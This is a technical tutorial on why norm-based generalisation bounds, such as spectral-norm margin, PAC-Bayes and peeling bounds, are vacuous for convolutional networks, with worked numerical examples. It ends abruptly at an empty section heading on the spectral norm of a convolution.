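# Why norm-based generalisation bounds are too pessimistic for convolutional networks

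## What a generalisation bound says about a convolutional network

A convolutional network is a neural network, used mostly on images, whose layers slide small blocks of weights across their input. After training on tens of thousands of labelled images, it can often classify new images with few mistakes. A generalisation bound is a theorem that puts an upper limit on the network's error rate on new images. Norm-based bounds are a large family of these theorems in which the limit depends on the size of the network's weights. For trained convolutional networks, this limit is usually far above 100%, so it would hold for any classifier.

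### Training error, true error and the gap

A common test case is CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks. Researchers usually train on 50,000 of them and hold back the other 10,000. The training error is the share of the training images that the network misclassifies. The true error is the probability that it misclassifies a new image, and researchers estimate it from the error on the held-back images. The generalisation gap is the true error minus the training error. A network with no training errors and a true error of 14% has a gap of 14 percentage points, or 0.14.

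The theory assumes that the training examples and the new ones are independent draws from the same unknown distribution (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026, *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*). The theorems therefore do not apply to a network that learns from daylight photographs and then has to work at night. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) lists changed conditions and deliberately perturbed inputs among the matters that classical bounds do not address.

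A bound is easy to get for a classifier that someone fixes before looking at the test images. Each image is an independent trial, and Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average of independent trials is likely to be from its expected value. With 10,000 held-out images and 99% confidence, the true error exceeds the measured error by at most 1.6 percentage points. The same argument fails on the training images, because training picked the classifier for doing well on them. Nagarajan (2021), in *Explaining generalization in deep learning*, discusses the mistake of applying it there at length, and also points out that a held-out test, however precise, doesn't explain why the network does well.

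The usual repair is uniform convergence, which means that training error and true error are close for every classifier in a class at once. It then no longer matters which of them training picks. For a finite class, the proof that Zhao gives applies Hoeffding's inequality to each classifier and adds up the probabilities of failure. With $N$ training examples and $|H|$ classifiers, every gap in the class is, with probability at least $1-\delta$, no larger than

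$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2|H|)+\ln(1/\delta)}{2N}}.$$

For a million classifiers, 50,000 images and 99% confidence, the bound is 1.4 percentage points. It is this small because it depends on the number of classifiers only through its logarithm.

The bound is still too large to be useful for neural networks. A network with 1.65 million weights, each stored in 32 bits, can take about $2^{52{,}800{,}000}$ different settings, so the formula gives a limit of 19, or 1,900%, on a quantity that cannot exceed 100%. A bound that limits an error rate to 1 or more is called vacuous, because it is true but rules nothing out. Sharper parameter-counting bounds have the same problem. In the standard form that Nagarajan quotes, the gap is at most of the order of $\sqrt{p/m}$ for $p$ weights and $m$ training examples, so the bound is useless once the weights outnumber the examples.

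### A convolutional layer, and the same layer as a matrix

Take a grey image of 3 by 3 pixels and a filter, which is a block of weights, here 2 by 2. The layer places the filter over the top-left patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the pixel under it and adds the four products. It then moves the filter along by one pixel and does the same again. There are four positions, so the output is a 2 by 2 array, as in the worked case in *Sparse Computations in Deep Learning Inference* (2025). For instance,

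$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0&2\\0&1&0\\3&0&1\end{pmatrix}\ \text{with filter}\ \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}\ \text{gives}\ \begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

This filter gives a high number wherever both pixels on a patch's diagonal from top left to bottom right are bright. The stride is the number of pixels the filter moves at each step. A colour image has three channels (red, green and blue), so the filter has a separate 2 by 2 block for each. Most layers have many filters, and each filter's output forms one channel of the next layer's input. Networks usually apply a simple nonlinear function after the convolution, most often the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Many also use pooling, which keeps only the largest number (max pooling) or the average in each small block. Max pooling over the whole output above gives the single number 2.

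The convolution itself only multiplies and adds, so a matrix can do the same work. Let the input be four numbers $x_1,\dots,x_4$ in a row and let the filter have two weights, $a$ and $b$. With stride 1 the outputs are $ax_1+bx_2$, $ax_2+bx_3$ and $ax_3+bx_4$, or

$$\begin{pmatrix}a&b&0&0\\0&a&b&0\\0&0&a&b\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}x_1\\x_2\\x_3\\x_4\end{pmatrix}.$$

The zeros come from locality, since each output depends on only two neighbouring inputs. The repeated entries come from weight sharing, since every row holds the same filter. The layer therefore has two free weights, while a fully connected layer of the same size would have twelve. With a stride of $s$, each copy of the filter starts $s$ columns to the right of the copy above it. *Unified Sparse-Matrix Representations for Diverse Neural Architectures* (2025) gives the general form of this pattern. The same construction works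 for images once their pixels are stacked into one column. *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning* (Dumoulin and Visin, 2016) gives the matrix for a 4 by 4 image and a 3 by 3 filter. It has 4 rows and 16 columns, and the filter's nine weights fill 36 of its 64 entries.

### Measuring weights and classes of functions

Norm-based bounds use a single number for the size of such a matrix, commonly its Frobenius norm or its spectral norm. The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. With $a=b=1$ the matrix above has six entries equal to 1, so its Frobenius norm is $\sqrt6$, about 2.45. The spectral norm is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. The input $(0,1,1,0)$ has length 1.41 and its output $(1,2,1)$ has length 2.45, so the matrix stretches it by a factor of 1.73. The largest factor for any input is 1.85, so the spectral norm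 is 1.85.

The gap between the spectral norm and the Frobenius norm widens as the input grows. With 1,000 inputs instead of four, the same two-weight filter gives a matrix with 999 rows. Its spectral norm stays just under 2, but its Frobenius norm rises to about 45, because the sum of squares includes the filter's weights once for every position.

The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest ratio of change in output to change in input. It equals the spectral norm for a matrix and 1 for the ReLU. Multiplying the constants of all the layers in a stack gives an upper limit on the stack's Lipschitz constant, so ten layers with spectral norm 1.85 each could magnify a small change in the input by at most about 470 times. The stack can reach this limit only if each layer's most-stretched direction lines up with that of the next.

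The first measure we need is Rademacher complexity, which describes how well a class of functions can match random signs. Each example in the sample is given a random plus or minus sign, and we choose the function in the class with the highest average of sign times output. The Rademacher complexity is the expected value of that highest average. Suppose the sample has two examples and the class has only two functions, one always $+1$ and the other always $-1$. Half the time the two signs agree and one of the functions matches them perfectly, scoring 1; otherwise the best score is 0, so the complexity is 0.5. On 100 examples the complexity of the same class is only about 0.08, whereas a class that can produce every pattern of signs has complexity 1 on any sample.

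The covering number of a class of functions is the smallest number of functions such that every function in the class lies within a chosen distance of at least one of them. For the constant functions with values between 0 and 1, and a distance of 0.1, five are enough (0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9). A proof can then replace the infinite class with a finite list, apply finite-class reasoning to the list, and account separately for the distance between each function and the nearest one on the list.

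### The basic margin bound

A network gives each class a score and predicts the class with the highest one. The margin on an example is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class, so it is negative when the network predicts the wrong class. If a picture shows a cat and the scores are 4.1 for cat, 2.6 for dog and less for everything else, the margin is 1.5. If the picture showed a dog instead and the scores were the same, the margin would be −1.5.

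Counting mistakes is awkward for the theory because the count jumps from 0 to 1 as the margin crosses zero. The proof therefore replaces it by the ramp loss, which is 1 for negative margins, falls in a straight line, and reaches 0 at a threshold $\gamma$ chosen in advance. The ramp has Lipschitz constant $1/\gamma$, and a standard lemma shows that passing a class of functions through it multiplies the Rademacher complexity by at most $1/\gamma$. The ramp loss is never smaller than the count of mistakes and never larger than the count of examples with margin below $\gamma$. For two classes, where the network needs only one signed score and the margin is that score times the correct sign, the result is

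$$\text{true error}\ \le\ \text{share of training examples with margin below }\gamma\ +\ \frac{2R}{\gamma}\ +\ c,$$

with high probability over the training sample and for every function in the class. $R$ is the Rademacher complexity of the class on the training inputs. The confidence term $c$ shrinks with the square root of the sample size and is about 0.02 for 50,000 examples at 99% confidence. With more than two classes, Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, apply covering numbers to the ramp losses directly, and so avoid a factor that grows with the number of classes.

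Suppose $R$ is 0.1 and 5% of the training examples have a margin below 1. With $\gamma=1$ the limit is $0.05+0.2+0.02$, or 27% error. Halving $\gamma$ might bring the first term down to 0.02, but it doubles the second, and the limit rises to 44%. If $R$ were 0.6, the limit at $\gamma=1$ would be 127%, and the bound would be vacuous even for a network that makes no training errors.

Large margins alone do not make this bound small. Multiplying the weights of the last layer by ten makes every margin ten times larger without changing any prediction. It also makes the complexity of the class that contains the network ten times larger, so $R/\gamma$ does not change. A useful bound must therefore measure the margins relative to the size of the weights that produced them.

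### The random-label experiment

Much of the work on norm-based bounds for deep networks responds to one experiment. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained standard networks on CIFAR-10 twice, once with the true labels and once with random labels, keeping the images, architectures and training settings the same. Two of the networks were convolutional, smaller versions of Inception and AlexNet, and the others were fully connected. The table gives accuracies without weight decay (a penalty on large weights) or artificially varied training images.

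| Network | Weights | True labels: training / test | Random labels: training / test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 100% / 85.75% | 100% / 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 100% / 76.07% | 99.82% / 9.86% |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 100% / 52.39% | 100% / 10.48% |
| Fully connected, one hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 100% / 50.51% | 99.34% / 10.61% |

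With ten classes, guessing gives 10% accuracy. The networks had memorised labels that carried no information, and fitting them took only a small constant factor longer than fitting the true labels. Convolution did not prevent memorisation either, since the small Inception network reached zero training error even when random noise replaced the images. On ImageNet, with about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, a full-size Inception network fitted 95.20% of the random labels and had 0.11% accuracy on the test images.

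If a bound on the generalisation gap depends only on the architecture and holds for every source of data, it must hold for images with random labels. The small Inception network has a gap of about 90 points on those images, so the bound must be at least that large. The bound is the same for true labels because the architecture is the same, although the gap is then only about 14 points. Letting the bound also depend on the images, or on training settings that ignore the labels, does not change this, because Zhang and colleagues held those fixed as well.

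The margin bound fails in the same way if its class contains every function the architecture can compute. Zhang and colleagues note that a class able to fit random labels has a Rademacher complexity $R$ near 1, the maximum for outputs between −1 and 1. A margin threshold $\gamma$ above 1 is useless because no such output can reach it, so the term $2R/\gamma$ is about 2 or more.

The argument applies only to complexity measures that ignore the data, as *the paper that killed deep learning theory*, a 2026 essay on the Alignment Forum, points out. A bound can avoid this problem if it uses a quantity that differs between the network trained on true labels and the one trained on random labels. The weights and the margins are both candidates. A bound of this kind already existed for linear classifiers. In the rough form that Nagarajan gives, the gap is at most about $\|w\|/\sqrt{m}$, where $\|w\|$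 is the length of the weight vector and $m$ is the number of training examples. For a length of 20 and 50,000 examples, that is 0.09, however many entries the vector has. If training on true labels leads to small weights and training on random labels to large ones, a similar bound for deep networks could be small in the first case and large in the second. *Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2021) lists several later attempts at tighter bounds, including the spectral-norm margin bound of Bartlett and colleagues.

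The 2016 experiments gave mixed evidence on whether this would work. With weight decay switched on, the small AlexNet still fitted the true labels but failed to converge on the random ones, as expected if memorising needs large weights. The small Inception network and the fully connected ones still fitted the random labels. Zhang and colleagues also tested a much simpler model on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, using the smallest-norm solution that fits the training labels exactly. On the raw pixels, its norm was about 220 and its test error 1.2%. After a wavelet transform of the images, the norm rose to 390 and the error fell to 0.6%. The comparison shows that a smaller norm alone need not mean a smaller error, though it does not refute a bound that accounts for both inputs and weights, since the transform changed both.

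## Proofs for general networks: how the spectral-norm margin bound is derived

The random-label experiment did not rule out a bound that depends on the trained weights and the margins. Bartlett and colleagues proved such a bound in 2017, and later papers on norm-based bounds usually compare their results with it. The bound holds for any stack of matrices and simple nonlinear functions, including convolutional networks, but the proof does not use the fact that convolutional networks share filters.

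### The bound

Take a network with weight matrices $W_1,\dots,W_L$, and let $h$ be the size of its widest layer or of its input, whichever is larger. The training set has $m$ images. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the training sample, every such network and every margin threshold $\gamma>0$ satisfy

$$\text{true error}\le\text{share of training examples with margin below }\gamma+\tilde O\left(\frac{\|X\|}{\gamma m}\,\Big(\prod_{i=1}^{L}s_i\Big)\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{L}\Big(\frac{b_i}{s_i}\Big)^{2/3}\Big)^{3/2}\ln h+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{m}}\right).$$

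The symbol $\tilde O$ hides constants and logarithms.

The data norm $\|X\|$ is the square root of the sum of the squared lengths of all training images. If each of the $m$ images has length $B$, then $\|X\|/m$ equals $B/\sqrt m$, so the bound shrinks with the square root of the sample size.

Here $s_i$ is the spectral norm of $W_i$, and the product of the $s_i$ is an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of the whole network. ReLU and max pooling over non-overlapping blocks leave this bound unchanged. If the blocks overlap and each pixel falls into at most $k$ of them, the pooling layer multiplies the bound by $\sqrt k$.

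The number $b_i$ is the distance from $W_i$ to a reference matrix $M_i$ that we must choose before training. It is the sum of the lengths of the rows of $W_i-M_i$, where each row corresponds to the incoming weights of one unit. This sum is the (2,1)-norm of the transposed matrix. Bartlett and colleagues use $M_i=0$ for AlexNet and suggest the identity matrix for residual networks, whose layers add their input to their output.

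With $M_i=0$, the ratio $b_i/s_i$ is 1 if only one unit in the layer has any incoming weights. It is 1,000 if the layer rotates a vector of 1,000 numbers, because each of the 1,000 rows has length 1 and the spectral norm is also 1. *Initialization-Dependent Sample Complexity of Linear Predictors and Neural Networks* (2023) criticises the norm used in $b_i$ because it can exceed the Frobenius norm by an arbitrarily large factor as the matrix grows.

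### Covering one layer

The proof starts from the basic margin bound and then bounds the Rademacher complexity from above. Bartlett and colleagues do this with covering numbers, measuring the distance between two networks by their outputs on the training images.

For a single layer, let $Z$ be the matrix of inputs, with one row per training image, and let $\|Z\|$ be its Frobenius norm. We want a list of outputs such that every weight matrix with total row length at most $b$ produces outputs within $\varepsilon$ of an entry on the list. The distance is the square root of the sum of squared differences over all images and units.

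The layer's output is a weighted sum of simple pieces. Each piece copies one input to one output unit, with a plus or a minus sign, so there are $2h^2$ of them. Draw $k$ pieces at random, picking a piece more often the more it contributes, and average them after rescaling. The average has the correct expected value, and its expected squared error is at most $b^2\|Z\|^2/k$. Some draw must do at least as well as the expectation, so about $k=b^2\|Z\|^2/\varepsilon^2$ pieces are enough. This argument is the Maurey sparsification lemma. There are at most $(2h^2)^k$ possible draws, which gives a covering number $N$ with

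$$\ln N\le\frac{b^2\|Z\|^2}{\varepsilon^2}\ln(2h^2).$$

Suppose the layer has 1,000 inputs and 1,000 units, every input vector has length 1, $b$ is 10, and we accept a typical error of 0.1 per image. The number of images cancels out, so $k$ is 10,000 and $\ln N$ is about 145,000, although the layer has a million weights.

The inputs affect the count only through their total length. If the images varied in only a few directions, the list could be much shorter, but the formula would give the same number. The list must also cover every matrix within the limit $b$, including matrices training would never produce.

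### Passing the error through the other layers

In a deep network the inputs to layer $i$ are the outputs of the layers below it. Their total length is at most $\|X\|s_1s_2\cdots s_{i-1}$. The small error that the cover makes at layer $i$ then passes through the layers above, and each of these can magnify it by its spectral norm. If $e_i$ is the accumulated error after layer $i$ and $\varepsilon_i$ is the new error made there, then

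$$e_i\le s_i\,e_{i-1}+\varepsilon_i .$$

If three layers each have spectral norm 2 and each adds a new error of 0.1, the accumulated error is at most 0.1 after the first layer, 0.3 after the second and 0.7 after the third.

Much of the bound's pessimism comes from this step. We assume that each layer below stretches the images by its maximum factor, and that each layer above does the same to the covering error, although neither the images nor the error need line up with the directions of greatest stretch. We also ignore that the ReLU shortens most vectors by setting their negative entries to zero.

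To cover the whole network, we make a list for the first layer, then a list for the second layer for each entry on the first list, and so on. The sizes of the lists multiply, so their logarithms add. We still have to decide how much of the final error $\varepsilon$ each layer may cause. If layer $i$ may cause a fraction $\alpha_i$, its contribution to the logarithm is proportional to $(b_i/s_i)^2/\alpha_i^2$. The total is smallest when $\alpha_i$ is proportional to $(b_i/s_i)^{2/3}$, which is where the odd exponents in the theorem come from. The result is

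$$\ln N\le\frac{\|X\|^2\ln(2h^2)}{\varepsilon^2}\Big(\prod_{i=1}^{L}s_i\Big)^2\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{L}\Big(\frac{b_i}{s_i}\Big)^{2/3}\Big)^3 .$$

The calculation also lets the errors from different layers add up in full, as if they never cancelled.

### From the cover to a bound on the error

A cover at a single scale would already give a bound, but covers at many scales give a better one. Dudley's entropy integral describes each function as a coarse approximation plus a series of ever smaller corrections, and adds up the cost of each. Because $\sqrt{\ln N}$ is proportional to $1/\varepsilon$, the integral costs only a factor of $\ln m$. The ramp loss contributes the factor $1/\gamma$. For limits $s_i$ and $b_i$ fixed in advance, the complexity term is then

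$$\frac{72\,\ln(2h)\ln(m)\,\|X\|}{\gamma m}\Big(\prod_{i=1}^{L}s_i\Big)\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{L}\Big(\frac{b_i}{s_i}\Big)^{2/3}\Big)^{3/2}.$$

These constants alone make the bound vacuous on CIFAR-10. If all 50,000 training images are scaled to length 1 and the reference matrices are zero, a margin cannot exceed 1.41 times the product of the spectral norms, and every ratio $b_i/s_i$ is at least 1. The input has 3,072 numbers, so $h$ is at least 3,072. The complexity term is therefore at least 21 for a network with one layer and at least 680 for one with ten, whatever the weights. Bartlett and colleagues use the theorem, without the constants and logarithms, to rescale the margins of different networks so that they can compare them, not to certify an error rate.

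Nobody knows the norms of a trained network in advance, so the last step of the proof lays a grid over all possible values of the norms, the data norm and the margin. It gives each cell a small share of the failure probability $\delta$ and applies the result for fixed limits to every cell at once. This adds only a factor of 2 and some logarithmic terms to the bound. But the bound depends on nothing except the norms and the margin, so a network that had memorised its training labels would get the same bound as a good network with the same norms and margins.

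### Ten layers of norm 1 and ten of norm 2

Increasing the spectral norm of each of ten layers from 1 to 2 increases the product of the norms from 1 to 1,024. We would need about a million times as many images to offset this factor through sample size alone.

Larger weights alone do not loosen the bound, since the margins grow with them. The bound becomes loose when each layer could stretch some vector by a factor of 2 but stretches the vectors that arise from real images by much less. If the actual factor is 1.2 per layer, ten layers stretch the images by a factor of 6.2, and the margins can only be of that order, but the bound still contains 2^10 = 1,024. This makes it 165 times larger than it would be with the actual stretch. Some later proofs replace the product of spectral norms with quantities measured on the training data.

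The other factor in the bound can be just as large. If $b_i/s_i$ is the same in every layer, this factor is $L^{3/2}$ times that ratio. For ten layers that each rotate a vector of 1,000 numbers, it is about 31,600, even though the product of spectral norms is only 1. The ratio is never below 1, so the factor is at least $L^{3/2}$. Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir (2017), in *Size-Independent Sample Complexity of Neural Networks*, infer that the bound becomes trivial once the number of layers is of the order of $m^{1/3}$, even if the product of the norms stays constant. For 50,000 images, $m^{1/3}$ is about 37.

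### A shorter proof with PAC-Bayes

Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro (2017), in *A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds for Neural Networks*, derived a similar bound without covering numbers. A PAC-Bayes bound applies to a randomised predictor, here a network with random noise added to its weights. It depends on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the distribution of the noisy weights and a prior, which is a distribution fixed before seeing the data. If the prior is a Gaussian centred at zero and the noise is Gaussian with the same variance $\sigma^2$, the KL divergence is the sum of the squared weights divided by $2\sigma^2$, so more noise makes it smaller.

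The noise must not be so large that it changes the predictions. If, with probability at least one half, it moves every score by less than $\gamma/4$ on every possible input, then the network without noise satisfies

$$\text{true error}\le\text{share of training examples with margin below }\gamma+4\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}+\ln(6m/\delta)}{m-1}} .$$

The remaining task is to find the largest noise that meets this condition. Neyshabur and colleagues prove that if noise $U_i$ in layer $i$ has spectral norm at most $s_i/L$, the output moves by at most

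$$e\,B\Big(\prod_{i=1}^{L}s_i\Big)\sum_{i=1}^{L}\frac{\|U_i\|}{s_i},$$

where $\|U_i\|$ is the spectral norm of the noise and $e$ is 2.718. The product appears for the same reason as before: every layer may stretch the disturbance by its maximum. Random noise in a matrix of width $h$ has a spectral norm of up to about $\sigma\sqrt{2h\ln(4Lh)}$, which determines how large $\sigma$ can be. Substituting it into the KL gives a complexity term of the order of

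$$\frac{B}{\gamma}\Big(\prod_{i=1}^{L}s_i\Big)\sqrt{\frac{L^2h\ln(Lh)}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\frac{\|W_i\|_F^2}{s_i^2}},$$

where $\|W_i\|_F$ is the Frobenius norm.

When it appeared, Neyshabur and colleagues' bound improved on Bartlett and colleagues' covering bound for dense weight matrices, because the first version of the covering bound used the sum of all absolute weights instead of the (2,1)-norm. Bartlett and colleagues then revised their bound, and Neyshabur and colleagues acknowledge that the revised version is strictly better than theirs.

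Neyshabur and colleagues also ask when their bound could beat parameter counting. Even in the most favourable case, where $B\prod s_i/\gamma$ is about 1, a network whose layers have similar norms needs $\|W_i\|_F^2$ to be smaller than $s_i^2h/L$. For ten layers, the squared stretch, averaged over all directions, must be less than a tenth of its maximum. A layer that rotates its input does not meet this condition because it stretches every direction equally.

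The 2017 proof adds the same amount of noise to every weight, although some weights affect the output far more than others. Yi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework for Norm-based Generalization Bounds*, describe these differences with a sensitivity matrix, which bounds how far a given disturbance of the weights can move the output. They then solve for the noise that minimises an upper bound on the KL, and this noise is smaller in the more sensitive directions.

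The gain depends on the sensitivity matrix. A diagonal matrix is valid for any network, but it replaces $h\ln(Lh)$ under the square root with $h^2$, which makes the bound about ten times larger for ten layers of width 1,000. A low-rank matrix replaces $h\ln(Lh)$ with the number of classes, which makes the bound about 30 times smaller for the same network with ten classes. The low-rank version holds only if perturbations of the network's weights fit the low-rank form; otherwise one has to use the diagonal version. Yi and colleagues also derive versions for shared filters. All versions still contain a product of norms over the layers.

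### Peeling off one layer at a time

An older kind of proof works on the Rademacher complexity directly. Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro (2015), in *Norm-Based Capacity Control in Neural Networks*, removed the layers one by one from the top. The top layer can raise the match with the random signs by at most its Frobenius norm, so we take this norm out as a factor. The next obstacle is the ReLU below it, and a standard inequality removes this at the cost of a factor of 2. Repeating the process down to the input gives

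$$R\le 2^{L-1}\Big(\prod_{i=1}^{L}\|W_i\|_F\Big)\frac{B}{\sqrt m}.$$

For ten layers the factors of 2 multiply to 512. Golowich and colleagues avoid most of this by applying an exponential function to the match with the random signs, peeling off the layers inside it, and taking the logarithm at the end. The factors of 2 then enter only through $\ln(2^L)$, which grows in proportion to $L$, and a good choice of scale reduces this to a square root. The factor becomes $\sqrt{2L\ln2}+1$, or 4.7 for ten layers. *On Size-Independent Sample Complexity of ReLU Networks* (2023) refines the argument by using the spectral and Frobenius norms together, and often removes the remaining dependence on depth.

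The bound still contains the product of Frobenius norms, which is very large for wide layers. At each layer, the peeling proof maximises the match with the random signs over all weights within the allowed norm, and the maximum is always reached by giving the whole norm to a single unit. A layer that rotates 1,000 numbers has a Frobenius norm of 31.6 because each of its 1,000 units has incoming weights of length 1, but the proof allows for a single unit with incoming weights of length 31.6.

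The table compares the proofs for ten layers of width 1,000. Each entry is the factor that multiplies $B/(\gamma\sqrt m)$, without logarithms and constants.

| Proof | Rotations, spectral norm 1 | Rotations doubled to spectral norm 2 | One active unit per layer, spectral norm 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covering numbers | 31,600 | 32 million | 32 |
| PAC-Bayes, equal noise | 31,600 | 32 million | 1,000 |
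| Peeling, factor 2 per layer | 5 × 10¹⁷ | 5 × 10²⁰ | 512 |
| Peeling inside an exponential | 5 × 10¹⁵ | 5 × 10¹⁸ | 4.7 |

With 50,000 images, $\sqrt m$ is about 224. If the images have length 1 and the margin threshold is 1, the value is below 1 only for the networks with one active unit per layer, and only in two of the four proofs.

Golowich and colleagues also prove a bound that does not depend on depth or width. If the product of the Frobenius norms is limited and the network still computes something non-trivial, then at least one layer must be close to a matrix of rank one, which passes on only a single number. The layers above it compute a function of that number, which adds little complexity. This bound shrinks more slowly, at a rate of $m^{-1/4}$ instead of $m^{-1/2}$. Golowich and colleagues acknowledge that the condition is also hard to meet, because Frobenius norms of only 2 per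 layer make the bound grow like $2^L$.

### Lower bounds

Bartlett and colleagues give a simple lower bound, which limits how much any proof could improve the upper bound for a given class of networks. It uses the fact that a ReLU network can compute any linear function $a\cdot x$. The first layer computes $a\cdot x$ and $-a\cdot x$, the ReLU keeps whichever is positive, the middle layers pass the result on, and the last layer subtracts the second number from the first. The product of the spectral norms is then twice the length of $a$. The class of networks whose spectral norms multiply to at most $r$ therefore contains all linear functions $a\cdot x$ with $a$ of length at most $r/2$, and its Rademacher complexity is at least a constant times $r\|X\|/m$. Any upper bound for this class must therefore include the product of the spectral norms, but the lower bound does not contain the sum over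 layers that appears in the upper bound.

Other lower bounds use shattering. A class shatters a set of inputs if, for every way of labelling them, some network in the class fits the labels with a fixed margin. In 2015, Neyshabur and colleagues shattered a set of inputs using a first layer with one unit per input, each responding only to its own input, and a second layer that assigns the labels. They conclude that if we limit only the overall size of the network's weights, the number of examples needed must grow exponentially with depth.

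The spectral norm raises a separate question, since it is the smallest of the norms in these bounds and a bound that used it alone would be much better. Golowich and colleagues showed that this would leave a factor of $\sqrt h$ in the Rademacher complexity, but their construction for networks with more than one layer needs an unusual nonlinear function. Vardi, Shamir and Srebro (2022), in *The Sample Complexity of One-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks*, settled the matter for ordinary ReLU networks with one hidden layer. Let the hidden layer have $n$ units and spectral norm at most $S$, let the output weights have length at most $b$ and the inputs length at most $B$. If the input has enough dimensions, the class can shatter a number of inputs of the order of

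$$\frac{(b\,S\,B)^2\,n}{\varepsilon^2}$$

with margin $\varepsilon$. The number grows with the width even though the spectral norm does not.

To see why, take an $n \times n$ matrix whose entries are randomly $+1/\sqrt n$ or $-1/\sqrt n$. Its spectral norm stays below a constant for any $n$, because the positive and negative terms largely cancel in every direction. Replacing each entry by its absolute value, $1/\sqrt n$, removes this cancellation and raises the spectral norm to $\sqrt n$, or 100 for $n=10{,}000$. The ReLU has a similar effect, since it removes the negative entries.

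If $S$ limits the Frobenius norm instead of the spectral norm, Vardi and colleagues show that about $(bSB/\varepsilon)^2$ examples are enough for any width, ignoring logarithmic factors. A limit on the spectral norm alone is enough in some cases, including networks with very smooth activation functions and some convolutional networks with one hidden layer.

### A loose proof or a rich class

A bound can be too large because its proof is loose, or because the class it covers contains networks that generalise badly, in which case a better proof would not help.

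The covering bound is looser than necessary in both depth and width. Golowich and colleagues point out that a network with one active unit in each layer computes the same functions as a single ReLU unit, so its complexity does not depend on depth. Yet the covering bound contains a factor of 32 for ten such layers. For a single hidden layer that rotates 1,000 numbers, the Frobenius norm gives a factor of 32, while the (2,1)-norm used in the covering bound gives 1,000. The Frobenius bound is also a theorem, so the difference comes from the covering proof.

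The exponents may also be too large. In the 2015 peeling bound, the number of examples needed grows with the square of the product of Frobenius norms, but the corresponding shattering construction only shows growth roughly in proportion to the product. *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2017) suggests that the upper bound could be improved, but only with a method that goes beyond the Rademacher complexity of the raw scores. *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) gives an example where a different complexity measure yields a bound exponentially smaller than a spectral-norm bound. The example does not compare either bound with the actual generalisation gap.

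A large product of spectral norms, by contrast, can make a bound useless however clever the proof. Consider networks with two output classes and ten layers, each of spectral norm 2. These networks include every linear function whose weight vector has length up to 512. Suppose the data consist of 262,144 equally likely inputs of length 1, all at right angles to each other. Adding up these inputs with suitable signs gives a weight vector of length exactly 512 that produces any labels we like, each with margin 1. So for any training sample of 50,000, one of these networks is right on the whole sample and wrong on every other input. Its true error is at least 80%, so any bound that depends only on the spectral norms, the margins and the length of the inputs must be at least that high here.

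Linear functions are less able to memorise real images. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, so at most 3,072 such images can be orthogonal to each other. Vardi and colleagues note that linear functions in $d$ dimensions can shatter only about $d$ inputs, however long their weight vectors are, although the Rademacher complexity keeps growing with the length. They prove that networks with one hidden layer can still shatter on the order of $bSB\sqrt d/\varepsilon$ inputs if the layer is wide enough, where $S$ again bounds the Frobenius norm. Their best upper bound is $(bSB/\varepsilon)^2$, and they leave open whether it can be lowered when the input dimension is fixed.

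## Proofs for convolutional networks: counting a shared filter once

Bounds for general networks treat a convolutional layer as one large matrix that repeats each filter at every position. Most of the norms in these bounds therefore grow with the size of the image, although the layer has no more free parameters on a large image than on a small one. Several later proofs avoid most of this growth by measuring the filters instead of the matrix, but they have been less successful with the product of spectral norms.

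### The cost of repeating a filter

Graf, Zeng and colleagues (2022), in *On Measuring Excess Capacity in Neural Networks*, calculate how much the repetition adds. Suppose a layer reads a feature map (a grid with several channels at each position) that is $d$ positions wide and $d$ high. The filters move with a stride $t$ that divides $d$, and the map wraps around at its edges. Each filter then acts at $(d/t)^2$ positions, and each of these gives the matrix one row that contains the filter's weights. If the length of a filter is the square root of the sum of its squared weights, then

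$$\text{Frobenius norm of the matrix}=\frac dt\times\text{Frobenius norm of the filters},$$

$$(2,1)\text{-norm of the transposed matrix}=\Big(\frac dt\Big)^2\times\text{sum of the filter lengths}.$$

For $d=32$ and $t=1$, the factors are 32 and 1,024. If a layer has 64 filters of length 1, their Frobenius norm is 8 and their total length is 64, but the corresponding norms of the layer's matrix are 256 and 65,536. With the same filters on a map twice as wide, the matrix norms would be 512 and 262,144.

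How much this matters depends on the proof. Peeling bounds multiply the layers' Frobenius norms, so ten layers at full resolution contribute a factor of $32^{10}$, or about $10^{15}$. The covering bound adds the layers' (2,1)-norms, each divided by the layer's spectral norm, so the factor of 1,024 enters only once. The inflation is also smaller in networks that shrink the image. One of Graf and colleagues' test networks has five layers with stride 2, which reduce a 32 by 32 image to a single position. The factors $d/t$ are 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1, with a product of 1,024. Their deeper network adds a layer with stride 1 after each of these five, which raises the product to about a million.

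The norms grow because a limit on the norm of the large matrix also allows a different filter at every position and connections between distant pixels. With 64 input channels and 3 by 3 filters, the layer above has 36,864 weights. Its matrix is 65,536 by 65,536, which gives 4.3 billion entries, and the general covering proof lets all of them vary.

The largest sum of absolute weights into any one unit does not grow in this way, because each row contains one filter's weights. Neyshabur and colleagues (2015) and Golowich and colleagues both prove versions of their bounds with this norm. The norm can still be large. For example, a filter with 576 equal weights and Euclidean norm 1 has an absolute sum of 24. These versions also multiply the norms across layers, and Graf and colleagues note that in practice this product usually exceeds the product of spectral norms.

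### Computing the spectral norm of a convolution

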